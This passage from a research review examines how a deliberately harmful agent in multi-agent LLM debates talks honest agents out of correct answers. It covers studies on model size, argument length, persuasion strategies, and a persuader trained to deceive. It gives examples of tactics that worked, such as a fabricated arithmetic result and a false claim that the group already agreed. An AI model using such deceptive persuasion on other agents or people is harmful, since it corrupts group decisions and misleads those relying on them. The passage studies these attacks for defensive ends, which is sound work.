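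Honest agents that know little are easy to mislead, but they also have fewer correct answers to be talked out of. In a group of three with one harmful agent, if the two honest agents are each right 20% of the time and their errors are independent, they form a correct majority on only 4% of questions. Persuasion can then do little further damage to the vote. If each is right 95% of the time, they form a correct majority on 90% of questions, but they probably know most of those answers too well to give them up. A harmful agent's extra knowledge may therefore matter most on questions that honest agents often get right but do not know reliably.

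Knowledge can also limit how much agents gain from honest debate. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) tentatively suggests that debate helps a judge less when the judge must revise an existing belief than when it lacks information.

An informed opponent of the harmful agent can help a listener who does not know the subject. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tested model judges on claims about Covid and climate change. The judges' accuracy fell sharply when a lone adviser argued for the wrong answer, but was steadier when an opponent also spoke. In what *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025) calls information-asymmetric debates, both debaters can read a text that the judge cannot see, so the honest debater can answer a misleading quotation with a better one. Honest agents in a group cannot do this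 if only the harmful agent has the documents.

### Giving the documents to one side, the other or both

A direct test would use three copies of one model, with one harmful agent defending a fixed wrong answer. The questions should be ones the model answers correctly 30% to 85% of the time, so that the honest agents start with some right answers but might give them up. All agents would first answer without documents. The experimenters would save these answers and continue each debate from them under four conditions, giving documents to neither side, only the harmful agent, only the honest agents, or both sides.

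The documents should contain accurate background on the question without stating its answer. Otherwise, the honest agents could simply copy the answer, and the experiment wouldn't test whether knowledge helps them resist an argument. In a fifth group, the harmful agent would receive equally long documents on an unrelated topic, to show how much it gains from merely looking informed. The agents should also revise their answers alone, with and without the documents, because reading may change their answers before anyone tries to persuade them.

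The main measure would be the loss rate, the share of honest agents that start with the right answer and have a wrong one after the first exchange. Two differences would answer the question:

Advantage of private documents = loss when only the harmful agent has them − loss when neither side has them

Protection from sharing them = loss when only the harmful agent has them − loss when both sides have them

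If the loss rate rose from 20% to 30% when only the harmful agent had the documents, and fell back to 20% when the honest agents had them too, the honest agents' access would have cancelled the advantage. If the rate stayed at 30% after sharing, the harmful agent would be making better use of the same material, and sharing documents would not protect the group. If unrelated documents also raised the rate to 30%, the appearance of research would be enough to explain the increase.

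The test would need to be much larger than the 100-question samples used in 2024. Each condition would need about 1,100 independent cases in which an honest agent starts out right to distinguish a 25% loss rate from a 20% one by the usual statistical standards. Comparing the same questions across conditions could reduce that number.

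## Does a larger model help the harmful agent?

When all the agents in a debate are copies of one model, switching to a larger model changes both the harmful agent and the agents it tries to persuade. GPT-4o's resistance in 2024 therefore does not show how size affects either side separately.

Separating the two effects takes four groups, which pair a small or large persuader with small or large listeners. If L(p, h) is the accuracy that listeners of size h lose to a persuader of size p, then

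Effect of a larger persuader = L(large, h) − L(small, h)

Effect of a larger listener = L(p, large) − L(p, small)

If a larger persuader added 10 points of damage and a larger listener prevented 10, a comparison of groups that each use a single model would show no change.

Calling a model "larger" or "stronger" can also refer to different properties. Size is a model's parameter count, and capability is how well it does on a test. Two models of the same size can differ widely in capability. Perceived expertise, which is separate from both, is how competent the author of a message seems to its readers.

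### Small and large models on both sides

*Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives* (Ko, Shin and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to the four-group design. In its experiment, one agent made the final decision after consulting five peers. Each peer chose an answer and wrote one sentence supporting it. Honest peers simply answered the question. Harmful peers all argued for the same wrong option, and their instructions allowed them to invent facts and claim false authority. The deciding agent read the five replies in random order and answered without giving reasons. The peers never read one another's replies, so the experiment tests a single exchange rather than a full debate.

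The next table shows how often the deciding agent was right when it ran on Qwen 2.5 with 7 or 14 billion parameters. In the last two columns, three of the five peers are harmful. BBQ is a set of questions about social stereotypes, and in the tool questions the agent picks which of ten software tools suits a request. The MMLU-Pro and BBQ figures are averages weighted by the number of questions in each category.

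| Questions | Deciding agent | No harmful peers | Three harmful 7B peers | Three harmful 14B peers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 7B | 39.1% | 29.9% | 22.6% |
| MMLU-Pro | 14B | 46.6% | 37.4% | 31.3% |
| BBQ | 7B | 92.2% | 75.0% | 69.7% |
| BBQ | 14B | 93.5% | 78.9% | 69.4% |
| Choice of tool | 7B | 74.8% | 69.5% | 61.4% |
| Choice of tool | 14B | 69.3% | 66.0% | 58.7% |

In every row, the larger persuaders did more damage than the smaller ones, by 5 to 10 points. Using a larger listener reduced the damage by much less. On MMLU-Pro, the 7B and 14B listeners both lost 9.1 points to the 7B persuaders, and the 14B listener did better under attack only because it started 7.5 points higher. When both sides grew from 7B to 14B, the loss rose from 9.1 to 15.3 points. The larger persuaders increased the loss by 7.4 points, and the larger listener reduced it by only 1.2.

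On a fourth question set, about whether a request needs a tool, the 14B agent did worse than the 7B agent. With three harmful 14B peers, the 7B agent was right 28.0% of the time and the 14B agent 8.8%. Random guessing would score about 50% on these yes-or-no questions, so the 14B agent was following the harmful peers almost every time. The 7B agent's accuracy fell from 46.4% to 38.0%, 32.8% and finally 28.0% as Ko and colleagues replaced its three harmful 7B peers with 14B ones, one at a time.

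Google's Gemma 3 gave a similar result when the deciding agent had 12 billion parameters. That agent's accuracy on MMLU-Pro was 41.6% without harmful peers, 32.4% with three harmful peers of 4 billion parameters and 23.1% with three of 12 billion. A deciding agent with 4 billion parameters scored 19.4% with the smaller peers and 18.1% with the larger ones. The difference may be small because the agent had few right answers left to lose.

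The effect of size was less clear across models from different makers. GPT-4o was the most capable of the six models on MMLU-Pro, but the 7B Qwen agent scored 25.2% against three harmful GPT-4o peers, higher than its score against Qwen 14B (22.6%) or Gemma 12B (22.2%). GPT-4o mini, the cheaper version, was as harmful as GPT-4o. Ko and colleagues suggest that a model is more easily persuaded by a model from the same family whose style resembles its own. This could explain Qwen's influence on Qwen, but not why Gemma was just as effective. GPT-4o's safety training may also have made its false arguments less convincing, but the study did not test this.

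Ko and colleagues call this part of their study "perceived expertise", but they varied the model and did not measure how expert each reply's author seemed. The deciding agent saw each reply under a number, with no name or title, so it had to infer any expertise from the text. The larger models may have seemed more competent or given better reasons for the wrong answer.

### One harmful peer or several

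A single harmful peer did much less damage, even when it was the larger model. On MMLU-Pro, one harmful 14B peer among five lowered the 7B agent's accuracy from 39.1% to 37.6% and did not lower the 14B agent's. The exception was tool choice, where the 7B agent lost 7 points with one 14B persuader and 1 point with one 7B persuader.

In a debate of three, an honest agent reads one harmful message and one honest one, so the setting with two harmful peers out of five may be a closer comparison. There, the 7B agent's MMLU-Pro score fell to 33.0% with two 14B persuaders and to 36.4% with two 7B persuaders. The 14B agent scored about 45% with either size of persuader. Larger persuaders therefore helped a harmful minority mainly when the listener was the smaller model.

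The next table shows results on MMLU-Pro as the number of harmful peers rose from zero to five. Every agent in a group ran on the same model, so comparing the rows does not isolate the effect of model size.

| Model | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 39.1% | 38.8% | 36.4% | 29.9% | 24.7% | 22.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 46.6% | 46.7% | 45.2% | 31.3% | 18.2% | 10.0% |
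| Gemma 3 12B | 41.6% | 41.5% | 37.2% | 23.1% | 10.7% | 0.5% |
| GPT-4o | 60.7% | 58.9% | 56.8% | 48.8% | 35.6% | 25.2% |

For the two Qwen models and Gemma, the largest drops in accuracy came near the point where harmful peers became a majority, which is consistent with agents counting answers. But the deciding agents also did more than count, since GPT-4o kept four-fifths of its original accuracy with three harmful peers of five, when a majority vote would be wrong nearly every time.

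In a separate test, Ko and colleagues asked the deciding agent to explain its answer. One question described a fight that began when a bartender refused to serve a man, who then threw a bottle at the bartender's head. It asked who started the fight. Three harmful peers said that this could not be determined, and the 14B agent agreed, writing that the majority of the responses pointed to that answer. Such an explanation may not give the real reason for the agent's answer, but it matches the pattern in the table.

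Ko and colleagues also had OpenAI's o4-mini, which reasons at length before answering, decide after reading responses from harmful GPT-4o peers. With five harmful peers, o4-mini was right on 71.7% of BBQ questions about race whose text stated the answer, while GPT-4o was right on 51.6%. On questions whose text left the answer open, so that "unknown" was correct, o4-mini was right 27.8% of the time and GPT-4o 23.7%. With only three harmful peers, o4-mini did much worse than GPT-4o on the open questions (66.8% against 88.2%). Extra reasoning seems to have helped the deciding model resist harmful peers mainly when it had a clear fact to check.

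The deciding agent's instructions probably increased all these effects, because they told it to choose an answer based on the other agents' responses and it did not have to answer alone first. The experiment therefore measures how peers influence an agent while it forms an answer, not how often it would abandon an answer it had already defended.

### Longer arguments and different styles

A larger model may also write longer or more polished arguments, so Ko and colleagues varied length and polish separately. In the length test, one harmful agent wrote arguments ranging from one sentence to three paragraphs. All agents in a group used models of the same size.

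| Questions | Deciding agent | One sentence | Three paragraphs |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 7B | 38.8% | 36.9% |
| MMLU-Pro | 14B | 46.7% | 46.0% |
| BBQ on gender, answer stated | 7B | 77.2% | 74.0% |
| BBQ on gender, answer stated | 14B | 81.4% | 71.9% |
| BBQ on gender, answer left open | 7B | 97.9% | 94.0% |
| BBQ on gender, answer left open | 14B | 99.4% | 99.3% |

On MMLU-Pro, the effect of argument length was at most 2 points. The effect was largest when the 14B agent had a passage that stated the answer, where the harmful peer's argument grew from about 53 words to 254. Ko and colleagues conclude that one long argument can be as disruptive as additional harmful peers. On these questions, that holds for the 7B agent, which lost about as many points from a second harmful peer as from the three-paragraph argument. The 14B agent lost 16 points from a second peer and 9 from the longer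 argument.

Length does not explain why larger models were more persuasive. Ko and colleagues report that the larger models' arguments were typically fewer than 10 words longer than the smaller models' arguments. A three-paragraph argument also has room for more false claims than a shorter one, so its effect may come from those added claims rather than its length.

Three harmful peers were told to stress their own credibility, to argue from logic and evidence, or to appeal to emotion. None of these styles lowered the 7B agent's accuracy further, and on some BBQ questions it rose slightly. The 14B agent was more sensitive to style. Appeals to credibility and to logic lowered its accuracy in every subject group of MMLU-Pro. All three styles lowered its accuracy by up to 7 points on BBQ questions where the text left the answer open, but had no effect where the text stated the answer.

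The comparison probably understates the effect of rhetoric. Even the "neutral" harmful peers had instructions to be persuasive and sound authoritative, so the experiment measured only what a named style added to already rhetorical arguments. Still, the results give some reason to doubt that a more capable listener is always safer. A model that follows an argument more closely may also be more easily persuaded by a well-made false one.

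### Listeners vary more than persuaders

Other studies found that the same models differed more in how well they resisted persuasion than in how well they persuaded. In *Persuade Me if You Can* (2025), Bozdag, Mehri and colleagues had pairs of models talk over several turns, with one trying to change the other's mind on matters of opinion or make it accept misinformation. GPT-4o and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 were about equally persuasive, and both were 30% more effective than Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku. But GPT-4o was over 50% more resistant to misinformation than Llama. These figures come from the paper's 2025 version, which Bozdag and colleagues revised in May 2026.

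Two models can therefore be equally persuasive but differ greatly in how easily they are persuaded. In a debate among copies of one model, switching from Llama to GPT-4o would change how easily the honest agents are persuaded more than it would change how persuasive the harmful agent is. The study provides little evidence about the effect of size, however, because OpenAI has not published GPT-4o's parameter count and the models also differ in training.

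*Moral Persuasion in Large Language Models* (2024) reached a similar conclusion with older models and difficult moral choices. The models differed far more in how easily they were persuaded than in how well they persuaded others. Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3.1 8B were the most easily persuaded, and together they changed their original decision in almost half of the scenarios. Persuasion was largely ineffective when the right choice was fairly clear.

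Model size may explain some of the difference between listeners. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models as Legal Decision Tools* (2026) cites Zhao and colleagues' 2025 finding that larger models, and models that reason before answering, are harder to persuade. Ko and colleagues found that size gave much less protection, perhaps because their deciding agent had no earlier answer to defend. Knowledge and reasoning ability may do more to help an agent resist persuasion when it has already committed to an answer.

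Even a capable listener can be misled. In *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs*, Tan, Chin and colleagues report that GPT-4o's accuracy on MMLU-Pro was only 27.3% under sustained misleading persuasion. A single persuader that keeps arguing its point over several turns may succeed where one sentence from one harmful peer did not.

### What a weak member does to a strong group

Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025) tested whether a strong majority can correct a weak member, as it should if greater capability reliably protects honest agents. In *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, they combined GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 8B and the older Mistral 7B in groups of three with no harmful agent, and compared a vote on the first answers with a vote after two rounds of revision. The next table shows the change in percentage points, averaged over five runs of 100 questions.

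| Group | Common-sense questions | MMLU | Grade-school mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three GPT-4o-mini | −0.8 | +0.8 | +0.4 |
| Two GPT-4o-mini, one Mistral | −2.2 | −2.0 | −0.4 |
| Three Llama | −4.4 | −3.8 | −3.4 |
| Two Llama, one Mistral | −8.0 | −8.2 | −6.8 |
| One GPT-4o-mini, two Mistral | −3.0 | −7.0 | −2.4 |

Two Llama agents lost 7 to 8 points after talking with a weaker Mistral agent that was honestly trying to help. About half of this loss also occurred when all three agents were Llama, so the weak member accounts for only part of it. Pairs of GPT-4o-mini agents lost at most 2.2 points, which is about the size of the statistical uncertainty. The evidence that a weak member can lower the score of a strong majority therefore comes mainly from Llama.

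Parameter count cannot explain these results. Llama and Mistral are almost the same size, but working alone, Llama solved 76.4% of the mathematics problems and Mistral solved 34.2%. Wynn and colleagues varied capability, not size, and capability did not predict which agents kept their right answers. On the mathematics problems, GPT-4o-mini and Mistral, the strongest and weakest models, were both much less likely than Llama to abandon a right answer.

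Agents of all three models gave up right answers most often when no other agent agreed with them. Wynn and colleagues tried to counter this by telling agents that they would receive a payoff only for correct answers. The instruction did not noticeably reduce the number of abandoned right answers, and in many cases the number rose.

In *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?*, Wu, Li and Li (2025) report a more favourable result for capable agents. They used logic puzzles in which each character is a knight who always tells the truth, a knave who always lies, or a spy who may do either. Agents first assigned a role to every character, then discussed the characters one at a time and revised their answers. The researchers ranked models by how well they solved such puzzles alone, so "strength" here means the ability to solve these puzzles.

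Teams of strong models did best at every level of difficulty. In an analysis of 745 cases, teams that started with 10 percentage points more of the roles right finished about 6 points higher, with the other measured factors held constant. This is partly because a team that starts with more right answers has fewer left to find.

The agents' responses to a wrong majority are more relevant to an attack. When Gemini 2.5 Flash started out in such a majority, it ended with the right answer in 34.4% of cases, and GPT-5 mini did so in 30.0%. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a smaller and cheaper model, did so in only 3.6% of cases in one of the teams. The stronger models were therefore much better at escaping a shared mistake, though they still failed about two times in three.

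Being strong did not clearly help an agent persuade its teammates. Teams whose strong agent began in the minority ended no more accurate than otherwise expected. Wu and colleagues also had another model identify the agents' good arguments in puzzles with eight characters. Teammates who received good arguments from GPT-5 mini reached the right answer 80% of the time, compared with 93% when the arguments came from the weaker GPT-4.1 mini. This gap may partly reflect who was listening, since GPT-4.1 mini's teammates included the strong Gemini 2.5 Flash.

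### Influence without size or accuracy

The table compares Grok's influence with that of the other two agents, using the full counts from *A multi-agent vision-language debate framework for zero-shot crop disease diagnosis* for 1,219 photographs of leaves. It shows how often each agent named each peer as the reason for a changed verdict, and the share of photographs on which each peer correctly identified both crop and disease when working alone.

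| Persuader | Changed GPT-4.1 | Changed Grok | Changed Qwen | Total | Accuracy alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | – | 17 | 882 | 899 | 36.6% |
| Grok-4.20-Fast | 122 | – | 324 | 446 | 32.6% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 145 | 10 | – | 155 | 18.4% |

The paper concludes that influence was "decoupled from accuracy", but the three models rank in the same order by total influence as by accuracy. Grok's influence looks less surprising because its accuracy was close to GPT-4.1's. Qwen is a better example of this decoupling, because it was by far the least accurate, yet GPT-4.1 attributed more changes to it than to Grok. Those changes did no visible harm to GPT-4.1's accuracy, which was 37.6% at the end. Qwen gained most from the debate, rising from 18.3% to 30.4%.

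Smaller trials with other combinations of models fit the paper's conclusion better. In a group without GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the most influential agent, although GPT-4.1 mini had been much more accurate on the same kind of photograph. Sonnet is probably the more capable model in general, so fluent reasoning may have influenced the group more than knowledge of plant diseases did. In another group, of GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and Sonnet, debate lowered the group's accuracy at naming crops from 82.0% to 79.0%. The paper attributes this to Sonnet persuading GPT-4.1 to abandon correct answers. But the group decided by a vote with nearly equal weights, so two agents could outvote the third, and the same fall could have occurred if Sonnet had persuaded only GPT-4.1 mini.

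Training can also make up for size. *Measuring and Improving Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (2024) found that larger models were generally more persuasive, but that smaller models improved significantly when trained on persuasive writing, some of it drawn from 1.57 million pairs of social media posts. Cheng and You (2025), in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, also made small models more persuasive by rewarding them for successful persuasion.

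Han and colleagues trained small models to persuade, and these shifted the opinions of Phi-4, which has 14 billion parameters, more than those of either smaller listener. On factual questions, Ju and colleagues' most damaging attack also came from training rather than from a larger model. A group that admits only small models would therefore still be exposed to a persuasive one.

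## Does persuasive skill win when the claim is false?

Since training can make a small model persuasive, persuasive skill needs a measure that does not depend on size. The measure should not depend on truth either, because a case for a right answer may succeed only because the facts support it. One solution is to keep the claim, the listener and the model that writes the argument the same, and improve only the argument:

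Gain from skill = adoption after the improved argument − adoption after the plain argument

Adoption here is the share of listeners that end up giving the claim as their answer. An "improved" argument is one that moves more listeners, even if its logic is worse. If a plain argument for a false claim persuades 20% of listeners and an improved one persuades 50%, the gain in adoption is 30 points. Improving an argument for the true claim also raises adoption, so skill favours the harmful agent only if the gain is larger for false claims.

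True claims seem to have an advantage. Tan and colleagues used the same seven ways of arguing for right and wrong answers. GPT-4o initially got 55.9% of its MMLU-Pro answers right. After three turns of arguments for the right answer, it had corrected 85.3% of its mistakes. After three turns of arguments for a wrong one, it had abandoned 51.1% of its right answers, which is the only effect a harmful agent needs. The comparison probably overstates the advantage of true claims, because a model is usually less sure of its mistakes and so gives them up more easily.

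### An emotional falsehood against a neutral truth

In *When Persuasion Overrides Truth in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (Agarwal and Khanna, 2025), one agent explained the correct answer to each TruthfulQA question in a neutral tone, while another defended a false answer with emotion and without admitting any doubt. A judge read both answers once, in random order, chose one and rated its confidence from 1 to 5. Agarwal and Khanna tested five open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, and in each test the same model played all three roles.

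One question was whether sharks can get cancer. They can, but the persuasive agent replied "Absolutely not" and said sharks have a unique immune system.

Agarwal and Khanna wanted a confident mistake to count for more than a hesitant one, so they weighted each verdict by the judge's confidence:

Weighted error rate = total confidence in wrong verdicts / total confidence in all verdicts

The confidence in each verdict is the judge's rating divided by 5, multiplied by the probability the model assigned to its choice. A rating of 4 and a probability of 0.92 give 0.8 × 0.92, or 0.736. Suppose a judge gets two verdicts out of ten wrong, with a confidence of 0.8 in each wrong verdict and 0.4 in each right one. Its plain error rate is 20%, but weighting by confidence raises the rate to 1.6/4.8, or 33%. The weighted rate can also rise because a judge has become less sure of its right verdicts, so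 it needs to be read alongside the plain rate.

All five models sometimes chose the false answer with high confidence. Most did so more often on questions that had not been selected to trick a model, perhaps because those questions did not look like traps. Phi-4, one of the largest of the five, stayed fairly confident even when it was wrong. Most models made the fewest confident mistakes when the word limit for answers was 90 or 120, and some made more when the limit was higher. Since the limit applied to both sides, this does not show that a longer false argument is more persuasive.

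The experiment has a larger problem as a test of skill. The false side had instructions to persuade and the true side had instructions not to, so a persuasive tone always came with a false claim. The judge also never answered without reading the arguments, so it might have made some of its mistakes anyway. The study shows that a confident falsehood can beat a plain statement of fact, but not how much of that success came from the rhetoric.

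### Eleven ways to argue for a false fact

*On the Adaptive Psychological Persuasion of Large Language Models* (Ju, Chen and colleagues, 2025) came closer to the definition above by keeping the false claim fixed and changing the instructions for arguing it. Each claim altered a simple fact. For example, the writer Eugen Roth worked in Munich, and the persuader had to convince a listener that he worked in Paris. The persuasion succeeded if the listener then answered "Paris".

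The researchers first paired four models in every combination of persuader and listener, without suggesting a strategy. Even the best persuader struggled to exceed a 50% success rate, and GPT-4o was by far the hardest to persuade. They then gave each model one of eleven strategies from psychology and had it persuade a copy of itself. The "fluency" strategy is named after people's tendency to believe statements that are easy to read, and "scarcity" after their tendency to value what is hard to get. The table shows success rates for seven of the strategies on 1,919 facts. GPT-4o's figures are averages over four groups of subjects, weighted by each group's approximate size.

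| Strategy | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Falcon 3 7B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None suggested | 29% | 44% | 68% | 19% |
| Fluency | 41% | 53% | 76% | 30% |
| Repetition | 26% | 55% | 73% | 23% |
| Scarcity | 42% | 46% | 69% | 23% |
| Authority | 33% | 42% | 61% | 21% |
| Quality of argument | 32% | 41% | 65% | 17% |
| Claim that others agree | 21% | 43% | 71% | 11% |
| Flattery | 21% | 34% | 66% | 8% |

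A single line of instruction could therefore add 8 to 13 points to a model's success with a false claim. The best strategy differed between models, but flattery made every model less persuasive. Asking for high-quality arguments also lowered the success rate for three of the four models. Perhaps the weaknesses in a case for a false claim are easier to see when a model tries to argue it carefully.

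Claiming that other people agreed also did little to persuade, except with Falcon. This is consistent with the evidence that agents follow the majority, because one speaker's claim that others agree is much weaker than several messages that express agreement.

These listeners did not have to give up an answer they had already defended, and no agent argued for the true fact. Many of the facts were also obscure, so listeners might not have known them well. Success fell for every model when the researchers reworded the question, so some listeners had probably picked up the wording of the false claim without believing the claim.

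Ju, Chen and colleagues then tried to teach the three open models to choose their own strategies, using preference training on pairs of arguments, one successful and one failed. With no strategy suggested, Llama's success rate rose by 1.3 points and Falcon's by 1.6, but Qwen's fell by 3.6. Qwen did worse after training in 8 of the 12 conditions. The highest success rate with any strategy rose from 41.6% to 43.7% for Llama, from 55.3% to 55.5% for Qwen and from 76.1% to 76.9% for Falcon. The researchers call the improvement significant, but choosing the right instruction helped far more than the training. The models' MMLU scores barely changed, so greater general knowledge probably does not explain the gains in persuasion.

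Models may respond to different arguments than people do. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) compared models' reactions to arguments with records of what had persuaded people, and found only slight agreement. The models gave more weight to signs of credibility and to arguments that stayed close to the topic, and less to novelty and emotion. The emotional tone that Agarwal and Khanna prescribed may therefore have been a poor choice against a model. All the models also became harder to persuade when they considered the exchange as an outside observer. An honest agent in a debate is a participant, so it may be easier to persuade than a judge.

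### A persuader trained on its listeners

The evidence for skill is much stronger when a persuader trains against the agents it will later meet. In the 2026 study by Ju, Sun and colleagues, the harmful agent was a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters, less than half the size of each of the three honest Qwen3.5-9B agents. It had to defend a randomly chosen option that it knew was wrong, and it could not change its vote. The agents discussed each question for three rounds, then the honest ones submitted final answers, and only those counted.

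The researchers first trained a model to imitate the honest agents. The harmful agent trained by trying to persuade this model, and in real debates it also used the model to choose among several messages. The next table shows the effects of training and choosing messages separately, over 400 questions from MMLU-Pro, each debated three times.

| Harmful agent | Honest agents' final answers right |
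|---|---|
| None | 68.9% |
| Untrained | 61.0% |
| Untrained, chooses among messages | 55.2% |
| Trained | 31.9% |
| Trained, chooses among messages | 25.4% |

Training accounts for most of the 43.5-point gap between the first and last rows. It lowered accuracy by 29 points with the same model, wrong answers and listeners, so this drop is close to a pure measure of skill. Choosing among messages lowered accuracy by about 6 points whether or not the agent had been trained, similar to the effect of best-of-N in 2024. Ju, Sun and colleagues got nearly the same result when they scored each group by its majority answer, with 69.1% right before the attack and 25.6% after it.

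They compared their agent with several earlier ones. The most damaging was the persuader from *Learning to Persuade Exposes How Easily LLMs Abandon Correct Beliefs* (2026), which Bozdag, Acikgoz and colleagues had trained by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for successful attempts. It lowered the honest agents' accuracy to 42.8%. A persuader trained with Ju, Chen and colleagues' preference method lowered it to 53.5%. Han and colleagues' small persuader, which had learned to change opinions, left it at 60.1%, about the same as a model with no persuasion training. Skill at changing opinions evidently does not carry over easily to questions with a right answer.

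The lead over Bozdag and colleagues' persuader came from a contest that favoured an agent trained for this group and this kind of question. Their persuader ran on an older model with 3 billion parameters and had learned to convince one listener at a time. On the questions it had trained on, the two did about equal damage. Even so, two separately trained persuaders each did more than three times as much damage as an untrained one.

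### How a false sum won

In one debate, the agents had to say what the Python expression sum(l) returns for the list 1, 2, 3, 4. All three honest agents chose the correct answer, 10. The harmful agent wrote that 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 = 12, dismissed the other options, and declared a "Final consensus" on its own answer. One of the honest agents, which had been told to be neutral and cooperative, then praised this "calculation" and changed its answer to 12.

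A single addition would refute the argument in this example, so it is not skilful in the ordinary sense. Ju, Sun and colleagues report that the harmful agent had learned to present a derivation that seems to lead to the wrong option, to assert that option confidently and to claim that the group already agreed on it. The message does all three. The false claim of consensus exploits conformity, so the result supports both the view that a persuasive agent can turn a group and the view that agents yield to agreement. It fits less well with the idea that lies are easy to refute, because the honest agent did not do the addition.

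The debate format probably helped the attack, because agents could write only one to three sentences before answering, which left little room to check a calculation. The suggestible agent in the group probably helped too, but it cannot account for the whole result. The three agents averaged 25.4% accuracy under attack, so even if the suggestible agent was wrong every time, the two neutral agents would have been right on only 38% of their final answers.

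The attack also worked on questions outside its training set, lowering accuracy on four other question sets by as much as on MMLU-Pro. Rewording the honest agents' instructions made little difference. But the researchers varied the model behind the honest agents only in a second task, not in the debates. In that task, three honest agents tried to agree on a number from 0 to 20 while the harmful agent tried to stop them. With the original Qwen agents, the trained attacker cut the share of games that ended in agreement from 45.8% to 14.0%, while an attacker that had only been told what to do cut it to 32.4%. When the researchers tried six other models as the honest agents, the trained attacker did more damage than the other attackers against four of them and was ineffective against Gemma 3 12B.

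The game has no right or wrong number, so it cannot show whether other models would give up a correct answer as easily. It shows that the same skill can be powerful against one listener and useless against another. The harmful agent also had unusual access, because it knew the honest agents' instructions and could learn from records of their past discussions. An agent already in the system might have that access, but an outside agent that joins for one debate would not.

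### Skill, size and willingness

Training appears to matter more than the differences in size that researchers have tested. When Ko and colleagues replaced harmful 7-billion-parameter models with 14-billion-parameter ones, the damage grew by 5 to 10 points. Training a single 4-billion-parameter model increased it by 29. The two experiments had different listeners and procedures, so the comparison is rough. Doubling a model's size is also a small change compared with the gap between a 4-billion-parameter model and the largest models in use, which nobody has trained for this attack.

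Cheng and You found that stronger models such as DeepSeek-R1 gained significantly more from persuasion, partly by adapting which information they revealed, so size could add to the effect of training. Small persuaders have had so much success mainly because researchers usually train small models, which are cheaper.

Results with current models suggest that capability alone does not reliably predict how persuasive a model is. *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026) measured how much different persuaders affected the same listener, GPT-5.4 Mini, in several environments. In the first, the estimated effect was 0.54 for Gemini 3.1, 0.46 for GPT-5.4, 0.44 for Kimi K2.6 and 0.20 for Claude Opus 4.6, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 had no detectable effect. In the third, the estimated effect was 0.38 for GPT-5.4 and zero for the other four models. The listener was always the same, so the differences must come from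 the persuaders and the setting, but all five persuaders are advanced models.

Some of those differences may reflect willingness rather than ability. Safety training can make a model reluctant to argue for something false, and Ju, Chen and colleagues blame this training for Llama's weak performance as a persuader. The harmful GPT-4o agent of 2024 sometimes gave the right answer against its instructions. Rewarding a model for successful deception probably removes such reluctance and also teaches it what works, so both changes may contribute to the 29-point effect of training. The distinction matters to anyone who hopes that a model's ordinary training will keep it from becoming dangerous, because that protection can disappear without any increase in size or knowledge.

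### If both sides trained

Ju, Sun and colleagues trained the harmful agent to attack. They also trained honest agents to keep their answers, but never to argue back. Their main result therefore shows what can happen when the harmful agent is better trained in persuasion than the honest ones. In contrast, the studies in which greater skill helped the truth gave both debaters the same improvement.

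A fair test would train two copies of one model by the same method and for the same time. One would argue for the right answer and the other for a wrong one, before listeners that have already answered alone. Suppose the listeners are right 60% of the time when neither copy has been trained, and 30% when only the copy arguing for the wrong answer has. If training both copies brings accuracy back to 60%, the damage came from the imbalance, and skill favours neither side. Accuracy above 60% would mean that training helps the copy arguing for the right answer more. If accuracy stayed near 30%, the learned tricks would work whatever the opponent said, and better arguments for the right answer would not help.

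The two copies would usually believe the same answer, so the one assigned to defend it would still have an advantage. Carro and colleagues found that debaters were more persuasive when they argued for what they believed. Choosing questions that the model gets right about half the time would keep this advantage from favouring the truth. The final listeners should include models that neither advocate encountered in training, or the test would measure familiarity with one listener as much as skill.

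*Battling against Tough Resister* is a precedent for the training itself. It describes a game in which a persuader and a resister learn by playing against each other until neither can gain much by changing its strategy alone. Their conversations are between parties with conflicting aims, and the resister has no true answer to defend.

Learning to argue may not teach an agent to resist persuasion, so the test would have to measure the two skills separately. Bozdag and colleagues found in 2025 that OpenAI's o4-mini was good at both, but Sakhawat, Anonta and Fahim, in *AREG*, found only a weak correlation (0.33) between the two skills across a range of advanced models. In their game, one model tries to get money out of another by negotiation. Resisters had the advantage overall, and asking for verification protected them better than refusing outright. An honest agent that had asked to have the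 addition checked might have kept its answer of 10.

Even if the truthful advocate clearly won, real groups would still have a problem, because the advocate in the test is told which answer is right. An honest agent in an ordinary debate has to work out the answer, and training it to persuade would also make it more convincing when it is wrong. If it were right on 69 of 100 questions and won every argument, the group would also be right on 69, so the other agents would have added nothing.

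## Do more agents, more rounds or fewer connections protect the group?

Whoever sets up a debate can choose how many agents take part, how many rounds they get and who reads whose messages, but cannot control how persuasive a harmful agent will be. In 1990, Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen published a simple model of how opinions change in groups of people. The model predicts the effect of each choice.

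### Agents that average what they hear

In the model, each agent has a belief between 0 and 1, which here means the probability it gives to the right answer. After every exchange of messages, its belief becomes

a × first belief + (1 − a) × average of the beliefs it hears

The weight a measures how firmly an agent holds on to the answer it reached alone. The average can give speakers different weights. Suppose that two honest agents start with a belief of 1 and a harmful agent stays at 0. Each honest agent gives the harmful agent a weight of w in this average and its honest partner the remaining 1 − w. With a = 0.2 and w = 0.5, the first exchange lowers honest belief to 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.60. In the second exchange, each honest agent's partner is now only 60% sure, so belief falls to 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.60 = 0.44. It then drops to 0.38 and eventually settles at 0.33. Because the harmful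 agent's belief never changes, the declines after the first exchange come from the honest agents passing their doubts to each other.

The belief settles at

a / (a + w − aw)

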